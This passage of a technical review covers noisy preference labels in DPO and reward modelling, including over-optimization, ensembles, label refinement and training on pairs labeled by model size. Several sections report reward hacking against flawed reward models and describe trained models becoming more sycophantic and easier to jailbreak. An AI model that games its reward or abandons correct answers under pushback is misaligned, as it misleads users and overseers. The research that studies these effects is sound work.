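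With 10% of labels wrong, the robots earned lower rewards under patterned errors than under uniform flips in 20 of 24 comparisons, though many of the differences were small relative to the variation between runs. The worst patterns lowered rewards much more. In one running task with 40% of labels wrong, the average reward was 309 under uniform flips and 2 when the most uncertain pairs were flipped, perhaps because the model has most to learn from those pairs. Some patterns did less harm than uniform flips. In a walking task at the same error rate, the reward was 360 when the flipped labels were on pairs of similar recordings, compared with 120 under uniform flips.

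RIME often did no better than the best of three methods with no defense against noise. It came first in 6% of the conditions in the running task, and in 37% and 44% in the two walking tasks. A method with no advantage would come first among four about 25% of the time, so RIME's filter seems to have helped somewhat in the walking tasks and hurt in the running task.

In the mildest case, the labels came from a real judge, a small vision-language model that compared images of a pole balancing on a cart. It got 46% of the pairs wrong, yet the learner came fairly close to the best result. When labels were flipped uniformly at the same rate, the learner failed completely. Most of the judge's mistakes involved nearly identical images, where a wrong label does little harm.

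### Why labels can't reveal a shared bias

When each pair can have its own flip rate, the formula for the recorded win rate is one equation with two unknowns, the clean win rate and the flip rate. If an answer wins 70% of recorded comparisons, it could be that 70% of careful raters prefer it and no labels flipped, that 90% prefer it and a quarter of the labels flipped, or that only 10% prefer it and three-quarters of the labels flipped. Collecting more labels would measure the 70% more precisely but wouldn't help distinguish between these explanations.

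Every method described so far relies on an assumption about the label noise. Robust DPO assumes one flip rate for all pairs, and FA-DPO assumes that flip rates follow a simple formula. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* argues that one high estimate of the flip rate is enough even when the rate varies between pairs, but only if every rate is below one half and every clean preference is certain. Dr. DPO uses the policy's own predictions to identify bad labels, while Pan and colleagues leave out labels that are inconsistent with the labels on similar examples. Neither method detects a bias that all raters share, because the biased labels agree with one another and with the model trained on them. No loss function can use the labels alone to distinguish raters who always pick the longer answer from raters who sincerely want longer answers.

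Nishimori and colleagues give an example of one-sided noise in which an annotator always prefers one model's answers regardless of quality. They prove that one-sided noise is equivalent to uniform noise if one shuffles the answers within each pair, but the proof requires error rates below one half. It doesn't cover this annotator, who is wrong every time the other model does better. Shuffling removes a bias toward the first position, but not a preference for one model's style, because the style moves with the answer.

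### Correcting a judge with human labels

The missing information has to come from outside the noisy labels. DeDPO, from Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, gets it from a small set of human labels. They developed it for image generators, with a vision-language model as a cheap judge. The loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\operatorname{mean}_{\text{all pairs}}\big[\ell_{\text{judge}}\big]}_{\text{cheap estimate}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{mean}_{\text{human-labeled pairs}}\big[\ell_{\text{human}} - \ell_{\text{judge}}\big]}_{\text{correction}}$$

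The judge labels every pair, including those that people have labeled. On the human-labeled pairs, the correction measures how much the average loss changes when the human labels replace the judge's. This change is added to the average loss computed from the judge's labels on all pairs. If the human-labeled pairs are a random sample, the two terms that use the judge's labels cancel on average, leaving the loss that human labels on every pair would have given, whatever mistakes the judge makes.

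In the earlier set of 1,600 pairs, the longer answer is better 75% of the time. Suppose a judge always picks the longer answer, and careful people label a random 400 of the pairs. To keep the arithmetic simple, we count the share of labels that each rule gets wrong instead of using the logarithmic loss.

| Rule | Conflicts with judge, all pairs | Correction from human-labeled pairs | Corrected total |
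|---|---|---|---|
| The longer answer wins | 0% | 25% − 0% = +25 points | 25% |
| The better answer wins | 25% | 0% − 25% = −25 points | 0% |

The judge's labels alone favor length, and the correction reverses the verdict.

In the main experiments, Pham and colleagues used 1,250 human labels and 3,750 from the judge, which agreed with people on about 80% of pairs. They scored the images with PickScore, an automatic measure trained on human choices.

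| Training labels | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human, plain DPO | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 judge, plain DPO | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 judge, DeDPO | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 5,000 human, plain DPO | 21.88 | 22.84 |

DeDPO matched training on four times as many human labels. On a second dataset, its advantage over mixing the labels nearly vanished, at −0.03 and +0.03 points. Another result suggests that debiasing doesn't explain all of DeDPO's gains. DeDPO still scored 21.90 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 when the judge was CLIP, an older model that agreed with people only about half the time. Labels that bad contain almost no information about human preferences, so the gain over 21.76 must have come from something else, such as chance or a difference in how the two losses behave in training.

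For this method, the human labels should be a random sample of the pairs the judge labels, because a sample of easy pairs would miss the judge's mistakes on hard ones. If the sample isn't random, the developer has to reweight it. The judge also shouldn't have learned from the same human labels. If it has memorized them, its labels will match the human ones on the sample, and the correction will shrink toward zero while the errors elsewhere remain.

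The sample of human labels must also be large enough, because the sampling error of the correction depends on its size, and adding more judge labels doesn't reduce that error. A 25% disagreement rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points with 400 human labels and about 7 with 40. How to divide a budget between human and judge labels depends on their prices and on how often the judge errs.

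The correction moves the policy toward the human labelers' choices. If the labelers also favor long answers, as the judge does, their labels will match the judge's on those pairs, and the correction won't remove the bias.

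## Hard optimization against a reward model trained on noisy labels

Random labeling errors become systematic once a reward model has learned from them. Suppose a stock phrase has no bearing on quality and appears in 20 training pairs, ten times in the better answer and ten times in the worse one. If 25% of labels flip at random, there is a 3.4% chance that at least 14 of the 20 labels will favor the answer with the phrase. Among 1,000 such phrases, this will happen to about 34. A reward model that fits a 14-to-6 split exactly adds log(14/6), or 0.85, to the score of every answer containing the phrase.

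The flips favored these phrases by chance, and a second set of labels would have favored different ones, but the bonus is now part of the reward model. Raters' random mistakes average out over repeated labels. The reward model, however, makes the same mistake at every training step, so the policy learns to produce answers that benefit from it. More data helps, because a phrase that appears in 200 pairs will almost never reach 70% by chance, but some phrases will always be rare enough to do so.

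### Choosing the best of many answers

The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Let the score S be the answer's quality Q plus an independent error E that averages zero. An answer can win because it is good or because its error is large. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected quality of an answer with score s:

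$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S=s] = \mathbb{E}[Q] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}\,\big(s-\mathbb{E}[Q]\big)$$

If quality and the error in the reward model's score both follow normal distributions with equal variances, half of any gain in score is, on average, a real gain in quality. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set therefore still helps.

That conclusion can reverse when the errors are distributed differently. A second scorer might measure quality perfectly on 999 of every 1,000 answers and add a random amount between 10 and 1,000 to the score of the other one. The table shows the average gains in quality over a single random answer, in standard deviations.

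| Answers to choose from | Score gain, normal errors | Real gain, normal errors | Real gain, rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.74 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

With 10,000 answers, the second scorer almost certainly makes a huge error on at least one, and it ranks that answer first regardless of quality. Yet it picks the better answer in 99.9% of random pairs, compared with only 75% for the scorer with normal errors. Accuracy on random pairs is therefore a poor predictor of how well a scorer chooses one answer from thousands.

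### Heavy tails and uneven errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that heavy-tailed errors in a reward model can cancel the whole benefit of selecting answers by their score. A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. If error is independent of quality and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, then raising the required score eventually brings the average quality of the answers that pass back to that of an unselected answer. If the errors are still independent but have light enough tails, and quality has no upper limit, average quality instead rises without bound.

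A KL penalty doesn't rule out this failure. Suppose the chance that the starting policy's answer scores above t falls as 1/t², so one answer in a trillion scores above a million. A policy that produces answers scoring that high once in 100,000 tries raises its average score by at least 10. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is less than 0.0002 nats, compared with 0.19 nats for choosing the better of two answers. The proof shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them.

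Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. Scores from Starling 7B on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, but the best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence from the original model and raise the average score by less than 0.03. These tests measured the scores, though, not the errors in them. The reassuring theorem also requires errors to be independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

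Even normally distributed errors can be harmful if they depend on answer quality. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes best-of-n selection when quality has a fixed maximum. If errors are normal and independent of quality, the selected answer's quality approaches that maximum as n grows. With independent Laplace errors, whose tails are exponential, it levels off above the average, and with independent heavy-tailed errors it returns to the average. But if normal errors vary most among bad answers, selection can do worse than choosing at random. One simulated scorer failed in this way despite ranking about 83% of pairs correctly.

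*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) estimates when the decline begins. Suppose scores are normally distributed among both correct and wrong answers. The mean is higher by d for correct answers, but the standard deviation is larger by g for wrong ones. The highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring correct one at roughly

$$n^{\star} = e^{d^2/(2g^2)}$$

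If the means differ by 1, this is about 7 answers when the standard deviations differ by 0.5 and about 3,000 when they differ by 0.25. A developer who tests only 16 answers could easily miss the second case.

Reward models plausibly make larger errors on unusual answers because their training data contains few similar examples. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025), reward models ranked 75.9% of pairs correctly when the answers resembled their training data token by token, and 58.1% when they did not. Answers unlike the training data became more common as the policy trained.

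It is less clear how often this matters in practice. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of tasks and reward models, with 32 answers per prompt, and found that failures were rare and confined to code generation. Those results can't show what would happen with 1,000 answers per prompt. In another test, a reward model that scored math answers without the questions did best when choosing from 4 answers, and its share of correct choices was 6 percentage points lower when choosing from 256.

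### Label noise in AlpacaFarm

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a simulator for cheap experiments, provided early evidence that randomly flipping preference labels can cause over-optimization. It replaced human raters with OpenAI models and used their labels to train LLaMA 7B. Labels from one GPT-4 prompt agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another person's did (66%).

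However, these labels gave a misleading picture of training. As optimization continued, win rates rose and then fell with human labels but kept rising with GPT-4 labels. The GPT-4 labels also made choosing the best of 1,024 answers look much better than reinforcement learning, contrary to the human results. The simulator reproduced the decline only after Dubois and colleagues switched to a varied pool of 13 simulated raters and flipped 25% of the labels.

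They then tested the pool and the flips separately. Without flips, results improved steadily as the number of answers grew, both with the single GPT-4 prompt and with the pool. Flips alone seemed enough to cause a decline, which was strongest when they were combined with the pool. Of the flip rates tested (0, 17.5, 25 and 35%), 25% was the lowest that caused over-optimization. A lower rate might be enough with fewer labels or harder selection, so 25% isn't a general threshold.

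Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed over-optimization even with noiseless labels from a large reward model. They also note that independent normal errors can't explain a decline in true reward, because such errors only reduce the gain. The flipped labels in AlpacaFarm must therefore have caused a more harmful kind of reward error, such as larger errors on unusual answers.

Dubois and colleagues also had people judge the trained models against an OpenAI model. The starting model won 44% of comparisons. Reinforcement learning on labels from the noisy simulator left it at 43%, while labels from the single GPT-4 prompt raised it to 50% and human labels to 55%. Human labels gave the best result even though a single human label differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time, compared with 10% for GPT-4. Matching what people prefer on average apparently mattered more than consistency.

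### Ensembles and other remedies

If reward models make different mistakes, a developer can distrust answers that the models score differently. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained sets of five reward models on labels from a larger "gold" reward model, with 25% of the labels flipped. They optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against the average of the five scores, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

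In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles improved final quality, as measured by the gold model, over a single reward model by up to about 75% with noisy labels and up to about 30% without label noise. With noisy labels, averaging the five models' scores still led to over-optimization, because one greatly inflated score can raise the average. Taking the lowest score or penalizing disagreement among the models prevented it.

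With proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, these two methods also needed a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

All five models learned from the same flipped labels and differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. Disagreement among them can therefore expose mistakes that depend on those differences, but not mistakes they all learned from the labels, such as overrating a phrase that happened to appear more often in the preferred answers. Training each model on separate labels would make their mistakes more independent but leave less data for each. Dai and colleagues found that optimizing against ensembles of four models often still led to over-optimization, and suggest that the models overrated the same unfamiliar answers. Their method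 penalizes tokens that would be out of place in the reward model's training data. It did better than ensembles or a KL penalty in their tests, but it can't correct the reward model's mistakes about familiar kinds of answers.

Another option is to match the amount of optimization to the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on how much quality can improve with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K. In simplified form,

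$$\text{gain} \propto \sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

The same form holds for noiseless labels and for labels with Bradley–Terry noise, although noise can reduce the gain a method achieves. This form fitted experiments in which reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the limit by only about 12%. The KL divergence of best-of-n selection is roughly log n − 1, so ten times as many comparisons justify choosing from about ten times as many answers.

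A developer can also look directly for the point where true reward peaks. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes adjusting the strength of selection to reach that point. Gui and colleagues use half of a set of prompts with known correct answers to choose a maximum n, the number of answers sampled per prompt, and check it on the other half. Their cap protects only against failures that appear within the number of answers they tested.

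### Using comparisons to repair training data

In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (2025), Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt tested a different use for unreliable comparisons. Before preference training, developers usually train a model to imitate example answers, called demonstrations. Ye and colleagues made both the demonstrations and the comparisons unreliable.

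In most of the experiments, a small model stood in for a fallible human supervisor. It learned from correct answers to half of the training questions, then wrote demonstrations for the other half. Another copy learned to choose the better of two answers. The experiments covered grade-school math problems (GSM8K), database queries (BIRD), and a mix of ordinary instructions and unsafe requests that the model should refuse (SaferPaca).

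| Task | Supervisor | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B |
| GSM8K | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 70B |
| BIRD | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 70B |
| SaferPaca | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B |

Imitating the flawed demonstrations made each larger model better than its supervisor, but much worse than the same model trained on correct answers. DPO on the supervisor's comparisons then brought little or no improvement, and sometimes made the model worse. On GSM8K, DPO helped when the comparisons were always right, even if the demonstrations were flawed.

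Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the comparisons to improve the demonstrations. It splits the demonstrations into two halves, trains a model on each, and has each model answer the questions from the other half. The supervisor then compares each new answer with the existing demonstration, and the answers it prefers replace the old ones, up to a limit of 15% per round. A fresh copy of the larger model then trains on the revised set. The table gives Mistral 7B's accuracy on GSM8K.

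| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| Conservative DPO | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |
| Robust DPO | 35.7% | 34.9% | 33.9% | 33.9% |
| Label refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

Robust DPO corrects for randomly flipped labels, so it helped little when the supervisor's mistakes came from faulty reasoning. Conservative DPO performed better, perhaps because it limits how much any label can change the policy.

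Replacing demonstrations without consulting the supervisor made the models worse on every task, so the comparisons contained useful information. But running DPO on comparisons between demonstrations and new answers didn't help much, and accuracy fell to 34.8% by the fourth round. Refinement's advantage therefore seems to come from how it uses the comparisons. A wrong choice in refinement puts one bad example into the training set, and the next model starts afresh, whereas each round of DPO builds on a policy that earlier mistakes have already shaped.

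Ye and colleagues also recruited online workers to supervise Llama 3 70B on 1,000 general instructions. The workers had one to two minutes to write each demonstration and up to a minute for each comparison. One worker described a "random forest", a machine learning method, as an unmapped forest. A worker later replaced this with the model's correct explanation. Over two rounds, refinement improved the model more than DPO did.

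These results are weaker evidence against DPO than those from the experiments with small models. With a weak KL penalty, DPO improved the model quickly and then leveled off, and with a strong one it improved the model slowly. The results resembled simulations with flawed demonstrations but reliable comparisons, which suggests that even hurried people could compare these answers fairly well.

### When a stronger KL penalty helps

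In the simulations, Ye and colleagues found that DPO on unreliable comparisons needed a strong KL penalty to improve the model at all. With perfect comparisons, a weaker penalty worked better. Gao and colleagues trained T5 models with DPO on deliberately corrupted labels and found that a stronger penalty didn't reduce the harm from noise and sometimes increased it. Coste and colleagues' experiments with a single reward model help explain the difference.

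| | Gao and colleagues | Coste and colleagues | Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label errors | Random, or more common on close pairs | 25% random flips | A small model's mistakes |
| Source of the training signal | One set of pairs from the starting policy | A fixed reward model scoring new answers | A fixed small model comparing the policy's answers |
| Starting policy | T5, trained on summaries or preferred replies | Pythia, trained on ordinary demonstrations | A larger model trained on flawed demonstrations |
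| Effect of a stronger penalty | No help, sometimes harm | Stopped over-optimization at a cost | Made some improvement possible |

The type of noise explains part of the disagreement. Random flips make the policy move less than it would with clean labels, and a stronger penalty reduces that movement further. A small model's consistent mistakes can move the policy in the wrong direction, and the penalty limits how far it goes. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Coste and colleagues also used random flips and found that a stronger penalty prevented over-optimization.

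Repeated optimization against a fixed scorer probably matters more. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, the policy kept producing new answers for the same reward model to score, so it could move toward whatever that model overrated. Ye and colleagues' DPO runs allowed something similar over four rounds, and accuracy fell each time. Gao and colleagues drew all their pairs from the starting policy and labeled them once, so the policy could not produce new answers for the labels to overrate.

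The starting models differed too. Ye and colleagues' policy had learned its supervisor's mistakes from the demonstrations, and the model that compared its answers came from the same small model. Correcting those mistakes required large changes to the policy. A strong penalty could limit the damage from bad comparisons, but it would also prevent those changes and therefore most of the possible improvement.

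The two DPO studies' results may also differ because they tested different ranges of β. Gao and colleagues' default was 0.5, while Ye and colleagues settled on 0.1 in their human study after trying values as low as 0.01. Raising β doesn't help once the penalty is strong enough. None of the three studies varied these factors one at a time, but together they suggest that a developer who trains once on a fixed set of pairs has less reason to raise β than one who keeps generating answers for the same scorer.

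## Labels taken from small models

Ye and colleagues gained little from DPO when a small model chose between a larger model's answers. Small models have been more useful for writing the answers. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) had two small models answer every prompt and assumed that the larger of the two had written the better answer. Nobody read or scored the answers, so the only expense was the computing time to generate them.

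### Weak answers paired with weaker ones

Geng and colleagues compared their method with the recipe for Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. In that recipe, strong models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, write the answers, and GPT-4o scores them for about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the 8-billion-parameter starting model but replaced the answers and the labels. In their best version, Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every preferred answer and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote every rejected one. The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and other skills.

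| Preference data | Score of the model that wrote the preferred answers | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Several strong models | 63.0 |

The best cheap data worked as well as the original data, although the preferred answers came from a model about as good as the one being trained. Even answers from a model 11 points worse helped a little.

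In a pilot study, Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of answers written entirely by weaker models. Imitating the preferred answers lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it from 63.9 to 64.5. They concluded that a model can learn through preference training from the difference in quality between two answers, which they call the delta, even when both answers are poor.

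The size rule's labels matched GPT-4o's on 80.5% of the Qwen pairs. Relabeling the pairs with GPT-4o didn't improve the result, which was 62.9 with GPT-4o's labels and 63.4 with the size rule's. If the other 19.5% of the size rule's labels were random errors, the 265,000 pairs would carry about as much information as 98,000 clean ones, which may be enough. GPT-4o's labels also made the model's answers about 200 characters longer, and one of the benchmarks penalizes length.

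### Three headings beat two

Geng and colleagues also tested the idea on a countable feature, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama 3.2 3B averaged 5.9 headings per answer. They trained copies of the model on answers with different numbers of headings, either by imitation or with DPO.

| Training | Average headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
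| Imitate answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Imitate answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers with 3 headings | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate answers with three headings reduced the number of headings it used. Training it with DPO to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two raised the number to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading, although no answer in the training pairs had more than three. DPO on pairs with equal numbers of headings barely changed the model, so DPO alone didn't cause the jump.

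Part of the explanation is in the DPO objective. Suppose one model, C, writes every preferred answer and another, R, writes every rejected one. Someone who sees both answers to a prompt in random order has to guess which one C wrote. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favor of y₁ are

$$\frac{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)}{p_C(y_2)\,p_R(y_1)}$$

where $p_C(y)$ is the probability that C would write answer y. This is the Bradley–Terry model with a score of $\log\,(p_C(y)/p_R(y))$. With unlimited data and a flexible policy, DPO therefore ends at

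$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Quality doesn't appear in this formula. An answer gains probability if C was likelier than R to write it, whatever the reason.

Small differences can have large effects because β is usually well below 1. Suppose a stylistic habit appears in 60% of C's answers and 40% of R's, and the two models are otherwise identical. The ratio is then 1.5 for answers with the habit and 0.67 for answers without it. At β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the odds of the habit by (1.5/0.67)¹⁰, or about 3,300. Real training stops long before this point but moves in the same direction.

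The formula can't explain why the model used more than three headings, since neither kind of training answer had four or more. The extra headings depend on how the network generalizes, and this one evidently learned that more headings are better. When two writers differ mainly in quality, the same kind of extrapolation can make a policy better than both of them.

### Two bad teachers and a better student

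Geng and colleagues proved a version of this claim for logistic regression, a simple classifier. Each input is a list of d numbers drawn from a symmetric bell curve, and each classifier corresponds to an arrow in d-dimensional space. A classifier's accuracy depends only on the angle between its arrow and the true classifier's arrow. At 36 degrees it is right 80% of the time, and at 90 degrees it does no better than chance.

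Two teachers label every input, and the student learns to prefer the better teacher's label to the worse teacher's. The teachers' effects on the student cancel where they agree, so the student learns only from inputs where they disagree, moving toward the better teacher and away from the worse one. On average, it moves along the difference between the two teachers' vectors, each scaled to length 1.

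This difference has a part that points along the true arrow and a part that doesn't. Write $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ for the cosines of the angles between the true arrow and the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student. Training helps at first if

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\, s$$

where s measures how far the error in the teachers' difference points the same way as the student's own error. The left side is positive whenever one teacher is better than the other, however bad both are. The right side is usually small in high dimensions, because unrelated directions there are nearly perpendicular. For a student that is right 80% of the time and teachers that are right 70% and 60% of the time, Geng and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of possible teacher pairs will help once d exceeds 2,000.

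The improvement can be tiny. If the three classifiers' errors in this example point in unrelated directions, the student's accuracy rises from 80% to only 80.2%, even if training stops at the best moment. If both teachers err in the same direction, subtracting one teacher's arrow from the other's removes most of the error, and the student can reach 87%. Shared errors cancel in this subtraction, whereas they make panels of judges less useful because a vote adds them together. That may be a reason to take both answers from the same model family, as Geng and colleagues did in their main experiments.

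### How large the gap should be

Geng and colleagues tested how the size of the quality gap affects results after DPO, using all 21 possible pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored 10,000 answers from each model on a scale from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap between the preferred and rejected answers grew to about 0.55 points, then leveled off. The original Tülu 3 data fit the same curve.

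The quality of the preferred answers mattered less. Once the model that wrote them was about as good as the model being trained, using a stronger one brought little further benefit. Qwen 1.5B was the only writer of preferred answers that was much weaker than the model being trained, and its answers helped less than expected from the size of the gap.

Two pairings made the model worse. In both, Qwen 72B wrote the preferred answers, and the 14B or 32B model wrote the rejected ones. During training, the probability of both answers fell. Geng and colleagues suspect that this drop is especially harmful when even the rejected answer is much better than anything the model would write, because training then suppresses good behavior even though the label is correct.

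### Olmo 3 and its successors

Within months, *Olmo 3* (2025) adopted the method for another open model from the Allen Institute. It labeled pairs by model size but no longer avoided strong models. Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answers and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones.

On a set of reasoning benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model averaged 70.3 before this stage. Imitating Qwen3 32B's answers lowered its average to 64.5, while DPO on the preference pairs raised it to 72.9. This supports the claim that comparisons can still help when imitation no longer does. It doesn't show weak answers improving a stronger model, because Qwen3 32B scored 83.2.

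For the version of Olmo that answers without lengthy reasoning, the developers compared size labels with labels from a GPT judge.

| Preference data | Average score | Instruction following (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.9 | 83.2 |
| Older judge-labeled data from OLMo 2 | 55.5 | 84.5 |
| New judge-labeled data from stronger models | 55.4 | 80.8 |
| The same, with deliberately bad rejected answers | 57.4 | 82.3 |
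| Size-labeled pairs | 57.6 | 78.6 |
| Size-labeled pairs and judge-labeled pairs | 60.4 | 83.0 |

Better answer-writing models and a better judge did not improve results on their own, probably because most answers were now good and the pairs contained little contrast. Always including weak models and using the worst answer as the rejected one solved this. Size labels alone did about as well on average as the improved judge data, but they made the model worse at following precise instructions. Combining the two fixed that problem and gave the best average.

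Scores on a chat benchmark and a logic benchmark peaked at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs labeled by model size, then stalled or fell. The labels also favored long answers, because larger models tend to write more. For chat prompts, the developers therefore discarded pairs whose answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens. This lowered some mathematics scores at first, but the resulting model, which wrote shorter answers, did better after subsequent reinforcement learning.

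Developers have since trained other models on the Olmo 3 pairs. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model that sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. DPO on the Olmo 3 reasoning pairs at first made the model less accurate. The developers found that a mechanism for spreading work evenly among the subnetworks was changing the main subnetwork for 54% of tokens. When they turned the mechanism off, the figure fell to 5%, and DPO improved the answers without harming reasoning. Both runs used the same labels, so when training on cheap labels gives a bad result, the labels aren't always the cause.

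### Other differences between large and small models

Larger and smaller models differ in more than quality, and DPO can amplify those other differences too. In safety tests by Geng and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 3B was easier to jailbreak, or trick into answering harmful requests, than Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The 3B model scored 57.6 for resistance and the 1.5B model scored 71.1. Training the Tülu model on pairs in which the 3B model's answer was labeled as better lowered its resistance from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on the original Tülu 3 data also lowered it, to 79.1, so the size labels explain only part of the drop.

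In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a more surprising case in Olmo 3. They asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model answered correctly, then pushed back with remarks such as "Are you sure?" and counted how often each model switched to a wrong answer.

| Version of Olmo 3 7B | Gave in to pushback |
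|---|---|
| Before DPO | 12% |
| After DPO on all the preference data | 32% |
| After DPO on the size-labeled pairs only | 35% |
| The same pairs with every label reversed | 0.6% |

Qwen3 32B, which wrote the preferred answers, gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. Blank and colleagues trained 15 more models on pairs from different writers. They found that the logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' rates of giving in accounted for 76% of the variation in how often the trained model gave in. The formula for DPO's optimum contains the same kind of ratio.

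This case is unusual because the preference data contain almost no examples of the behavior. Only 11 of about 260,000 pairs involve a user correcting a fact, and none of those shows a model abandoning a right answer. Preferred and rejected answers agreed with the user about equally often, at 5.9% and 6.4%. When exactly one answer endorsed a user's false claim, that answer was the preferred one only 10.6% of the time. Someone checking these labels one by one would have little reason to change them.

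Blank and colleagues also tried filtering the data, but removing up to 60,000 of the pairs that a detection method linked most closely to sycophancy had little effect. Training only to imitate the preferred answers raised sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did. The sycophancy seems to come from many faint differences between the two writers that add up over the whole dataset. Judge-labeled pairs from a pool of 23 models also raised sycophancy, but less than half as much as the full data did.

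### Evidence that single pairs fail

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give the most direct evidence against size labels. Suppose a stylistic feature appears in a share $p_c$ of one model's answers and $p_r$ of the other's. Someone who knows nothing else about two answers can use it to guess which one is preferred, with accuracy

$$\frac12 + \frac12\,|p_c - p_r|$$

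When one model writes every preferred answer and another writes every rejected one, the first model's habits help predict the label. If a habit appears in 60% of the first model's answers and 40% of the second's, 60% of the answers with that habit are preferred. Adding prompts doesn't reduce this share, because the same model still writes every preferred answer. Habits predict the label less well when many models contribute answers and each model wins some comparisons and loses others.

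Curci and colleagues took the judge-labeled preference data for OLMo 2 1B and replaced the answers with ones from a single pair of models. The original data raised OLMo 2 1B's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. Data from single pairs lowered it by 0.1 points on average across the pairs they tried. They saw the same pattern in other models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

Curci and colleagues then trained a classifier to tell preferred answers from rejected ones on grade-school math problems, using only formatting such as bold text and hash marks. For one pair of models, it ranked a random preferred answer above a random rejected one 83% of the time, and for another it did so every time. Policies also learned to rank single-pair data correctly about 27 percentage points more often than judge-labeled data, but their benchmark scores were no better. Curci and colleagues attribute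 this to reward hacking on style, although a larger gap in quality would also make pairs easier to rank. The decisive test would have been to remove the stylistic differences and train again, which they didn't do.

These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. Geng and colleagues used a single pair of Qwen models to match the judge-labeled data on OLMo 2 7B (55.0 against 54.8). In Olmo 3, labels based on model size beat the older judge-labeled data.

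Length could account for part of the difference. In Geng and colleagues' best dataset, preferred answers averaged 709 tokens and rejected ones 777, possibly because the smaller model sometimes repeated itself until it hit the length limit. Curci and colleagues discarded answers that hit the limit, and in their Qwen3 pairs the preferred answer was longer 82% of the time. But they also tried pairs of OLMo 2 models whose answers were almost the same length, and those did badly too.

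The starting models also differed. Curci and colleagues mostly trained finished chat models, which may have had less to gain. Geng and colleagues' main experiments and Olmo 3 used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no previous preference training. OLMo 2 1B also had no previous preference training, but it is much smaller. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

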